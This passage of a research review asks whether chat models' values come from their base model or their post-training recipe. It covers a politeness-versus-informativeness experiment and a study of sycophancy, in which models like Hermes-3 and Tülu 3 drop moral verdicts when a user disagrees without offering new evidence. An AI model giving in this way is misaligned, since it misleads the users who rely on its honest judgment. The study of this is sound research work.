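$U_{\text{inf}}$ measures how well the reply conveys the true rating, and $U_{\text{soc}}$ measures how good it will make the listener feel. $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well it creates the impression the speaker wants to give. The parameter $\phi$ describes that impression, from 0 for a speaker who wants to seem purely kind to 1 for one who wants to seem purely informative. The researchers fitted the weights $\omega$ and the value of $\phi$ to each model's choices.

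The experiments covered all eight combinations of two starting models (the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two datasets (UltraFeedback and Anthropic's early human comparisons), and two preference optimization methods (DPO and PPO). Each run made one pass of SFT on the preferred answers and then one pass of preference optimization.

The Qwen models gave more weight to informing the listener than the Llama models did, with both datasets and both methods. For both starting models, UltraFeedback produced a higher weight on information than Anthropic's comparisons did, which makes sense because its developers wanted truthful answers that followed instructions. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the feedback data shifts the path that a base model sets but doesn't make the two bases converge. Christian and colleagues describe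 the same results as gaps that narrow without closing.

One of the four measures is an exception. With PPO, all four combinations of starting model and dataset ended with $\phi$ at about 0.7. With DPO, the Qwen models went almost to 1 and the Llama models stayed lower. All the PPO runs took their rewards from ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B and one of the ten that Christian and colleagues tested. On this measure, then, a shared reward model with a Llama base moved different starting models to the same position. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from a single measure and PPO and DPO differ in other ways.

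The politeness experiment also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the companies' post-training, because Alibaba and Meta had already turned both starting models into assistants. The lasting difference between Qwen and Llama could come from Meta's raters. Christian and colleagues had the same problem but could check the pretrained versions, and this experiment has no such check.

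### Siblings that give in on different questions

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, from October 2026, suggests the opposite. Sycophancy here means changing an answer to please a user who has offered no new evidence. The researchers tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, each a path from early pretraining to a released model. They used 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts.

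After each account, the researchers wrote the assistant's verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". The user then disagreed, challenged the answer or made a neutral remark, and asked for the verdict again. Because every checkpoint started from the same verdicts, differences in the model's first answer couldn't affect the comparison. The researchers measured how much more often the model dropped a verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

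Hermes-3 and Meta's own chat model both start from the Llama 3.1 8B base. On the peanut account, disagreement raised the chance of dropping the verdict from 12 to 94 percent for Hermes-3, but only from 49 to 60 percent for Meta's model. The researchers chose this account because the two models differ so much on it, so it shows how much models with the same base can differ but not how much they usually do.

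In most lineages, the general tendency to give in to disagreement was present before post-training. During OLMo 3 7B's pretraining, the effect of disagreement jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when the developer began to mix in instruction data. Across lineages, the average effect changed by a median of 11 points between the base and released models, rising in some and falling in others. So a base model can pass on a general readiness to give in, though some of that readiness may come from assistant-style text that developers now add before post-training.

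Which accounts a model gives in on is what the study mainly tried to predict. Some accounts are so close to the line that a model changes its verdict even without pressure, and two checkpoints may look alike just because of those. The researchers therefore predicted a released model's pattern twice. They used only an earlier checkpoint's ordinary answers, meaning those it gave without pressure, and then added that checkpoint's own pattern of giving in. If $E_1$ is the squared prediction error from the ordinary answers alone and $E_2$ is the error after adding the pattern, the improvement is

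$$I=1-\frac{E_2}{E_1}$$

If the error falls from 100 to 15, $I=0.85$. This is the result for Tülu 3 8B when the earlier checkpoint is the one after its own DPO stage. The table shows the results for giving in to a stated opinion.

| Released model | From its base | From its own SFT | From its own DPO | From a sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
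| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| OLMo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |

The high figures for DPO are expected because only the last stage of training separates those checkpoints from the released models. The low figures for the base and the sibling are more informative, especially for OLMo 3, whose Instruct model starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. Those two siblings share a base and much of their post-training, yet they give in on largely different accounts. The same ranking mostly held when the researchers replaced the moral accounts with 240 factual claims.

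The base model was much better at predicting models that skipped SFT. For five versions of OLMo 3 7B trained by reinforcement learning alone, the improvement ranged from 0.33 to 0.94 on a measure that pools all types of user pressure. It was highest for the version trained on mathematics and lowest for the one trained to follow precise instructions. Rewarding correct math answers apparently changes a model's reaction to moral disagreement very little.

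The pattern is also partly visible in the base model. When the researchers added a reading of the Llama base's internal activity to the prediction for Tülu 3 8B, the error fell by a further 18 percentage points. Some of that gain reflects information that unrelated models also contain, and the whole gain was far too small to make the base as good a predictor as Tülu's own DPO checkpoint.

This is evidence that a shared base is not enough to make chat models behave alike, but it doesn't show that shared post-training would do so. Testing that would require giving two different bases the same post-training, and the comparisons here all keep the base fixed. A score for unrelated chat models would also help. If two models with nothing in common also scored 0.19, even the small similarity between Tülu 3 8B and its sibling would not be due to their shared Llama base.

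### Why the answers differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from a difference in what the studies subtract before comparing models. At some pretraining checkpoints, the ordinary answers alone explained 30 to 45 percent of the variation in a released model's pattern of giving in. The sycophancy study removed that part and analyzed only the remaining variation, while Itzhak and colleagues compared whole profiles, including anything that sibling models inherit through their ordinary judgments.

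Suppose, for example, that 45 percent of the variation in each of two sibling models' patterns comes from judgments they both inherited, and the other 55 percent comes from their separate post-training and is uncorrelated between them. Their patterns will correlate at 0.45, so an analysis of whole profiles could well put them in the same group. Subtracting the inherited part reduces the correlation to zero.

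The sycophancy study includes one comparison without the subtraction. The researchers took the fifth of the accounts on which Tülu 3 70B was most sensitive to pressure and checked how many were also in other models' most sensitive fifth. A random fifth would contain 20 percent of them. A sibling's contained 50 percent, and that of Tülu's own DPO checkpoint contained 90 percent. The siblings therefore overlap much more than chance would predict, although some of the overlap may come from accounts that are hard for every model.

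The subtraction removes a model's ordinary verdicts, such as the one on the peanut cookies, even though those verdicts express its values. Two siblings could agree on nearly all 240 verdicts and still give in on different ones when someone disagrees. So the study is good evidence about a particular vulnerability, but much weaker evidence about whether siblings hold the same moral positions.

The studies also differ in their level of detail. Itzhak and colleagues averaged 200 scenarios for most of their biases, and Christian and colleagues took the median rank of many words, while the sycophancy study compared single accounts. Averages can reveal a weak tendency across all of a base model's behavior, but on any one question that tendency may matter less than particular examples in the post-training data. The cross-tuning results fit this, since the base model's advantage over the dataset shrank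 when the comparison used individual scenarios instead of averages.

The amount of training also differs. Itzhak and colleagues used only LoRA on about 350,000 examples, while the released Tülu 3 models went through about a million SFT examples, then DPO and reinforcement learning. In the idealized mathematics of reward training, models that share a base can end up more alike than models that share a reward if the reward is weak, while a strong reward has the opposite effect. The experiments give this some support. Gemma and Llama reward models grew more similar as the number of comparisons rose, and the base model predicted the trained OLMo best where training had put the least pressure on it to change.

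But longer training doesn't always remove the base's influence. The Llama 2 and Mistral models in the replication had ordinary full fine-tuning and still grouped by base, and the gap between Qwen and Llama reward models remained even with the largest dataset. Nobody has varied the subtraction, the level of detail and the amount of training one at a time, so we can't say which explains most of the disagreement. Running the 32 bias tests on Tülu 3, Hermes-3 and Meta's chat model would be an easy first step. If these three models, which share a base, still grouped together, apart from chat models with other bases, heavy post-training could not be the main reason for the disagreement.

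### Full recipes on several bases

None of these four studies puts several base models through several complete modern recipes each and compares the values of the resulting models. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset, but they stopped after SFT and measured biases. Christian and colleagues measured how reward models score words about values, but reward models don't talk to users. The politeness experiment trained chat models, but it started from finished assistants and tested only one conflict. The sycophancy study covers full recipes but doesn't repeat any of them on a base model from another family.

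With three bases and three recipes, such an experiment would produce nine chat models and 36 pairs. Nine pairs would share only a base, nine would share only a recipe, and 18 would share neither. Comparing the first two groups would test the sibling claim. Comparing the pairs that share only a recipe with the 18 that share neither would be more useful for learning why models from different companies agree. If sharing a recipe made models agree much more, similar post-training could explain much of the agreement between companies' models. If the 18 pairs agreed almost as closely, the cause would have to be something all nine models have in common.

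If every combination of base model and post-training recipe produced similar values, the cause could be the web text behind every base or something common to every recipe. Most public recipes contain answers written by OpenAI's models, so different recipes may train models to express similar opinions. At least one recipe would therefore need examples that people wrote without a chatbot's help, preferably applied to a base model whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT. Researchers would also need several runs of each combination, because changing only the random seed can move a bias score by more than half its maximum value.

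Part of this experiment needs no new training. The Allen Institute developed its Tülu 3 recipe on Llama 3.1, then applied much of it to its own OLMo 2 base. Both sets of models are public, as are several other chat models built on Llama 3.1. Anyone could ask these models the same questions about immigration, honesty and personal freedom, and see whether Tülu 3's answers are closer to those of the OLMo 2 chat model, which shares much of its recipe, or to those of the other Llama 3.1 models, which share its base.
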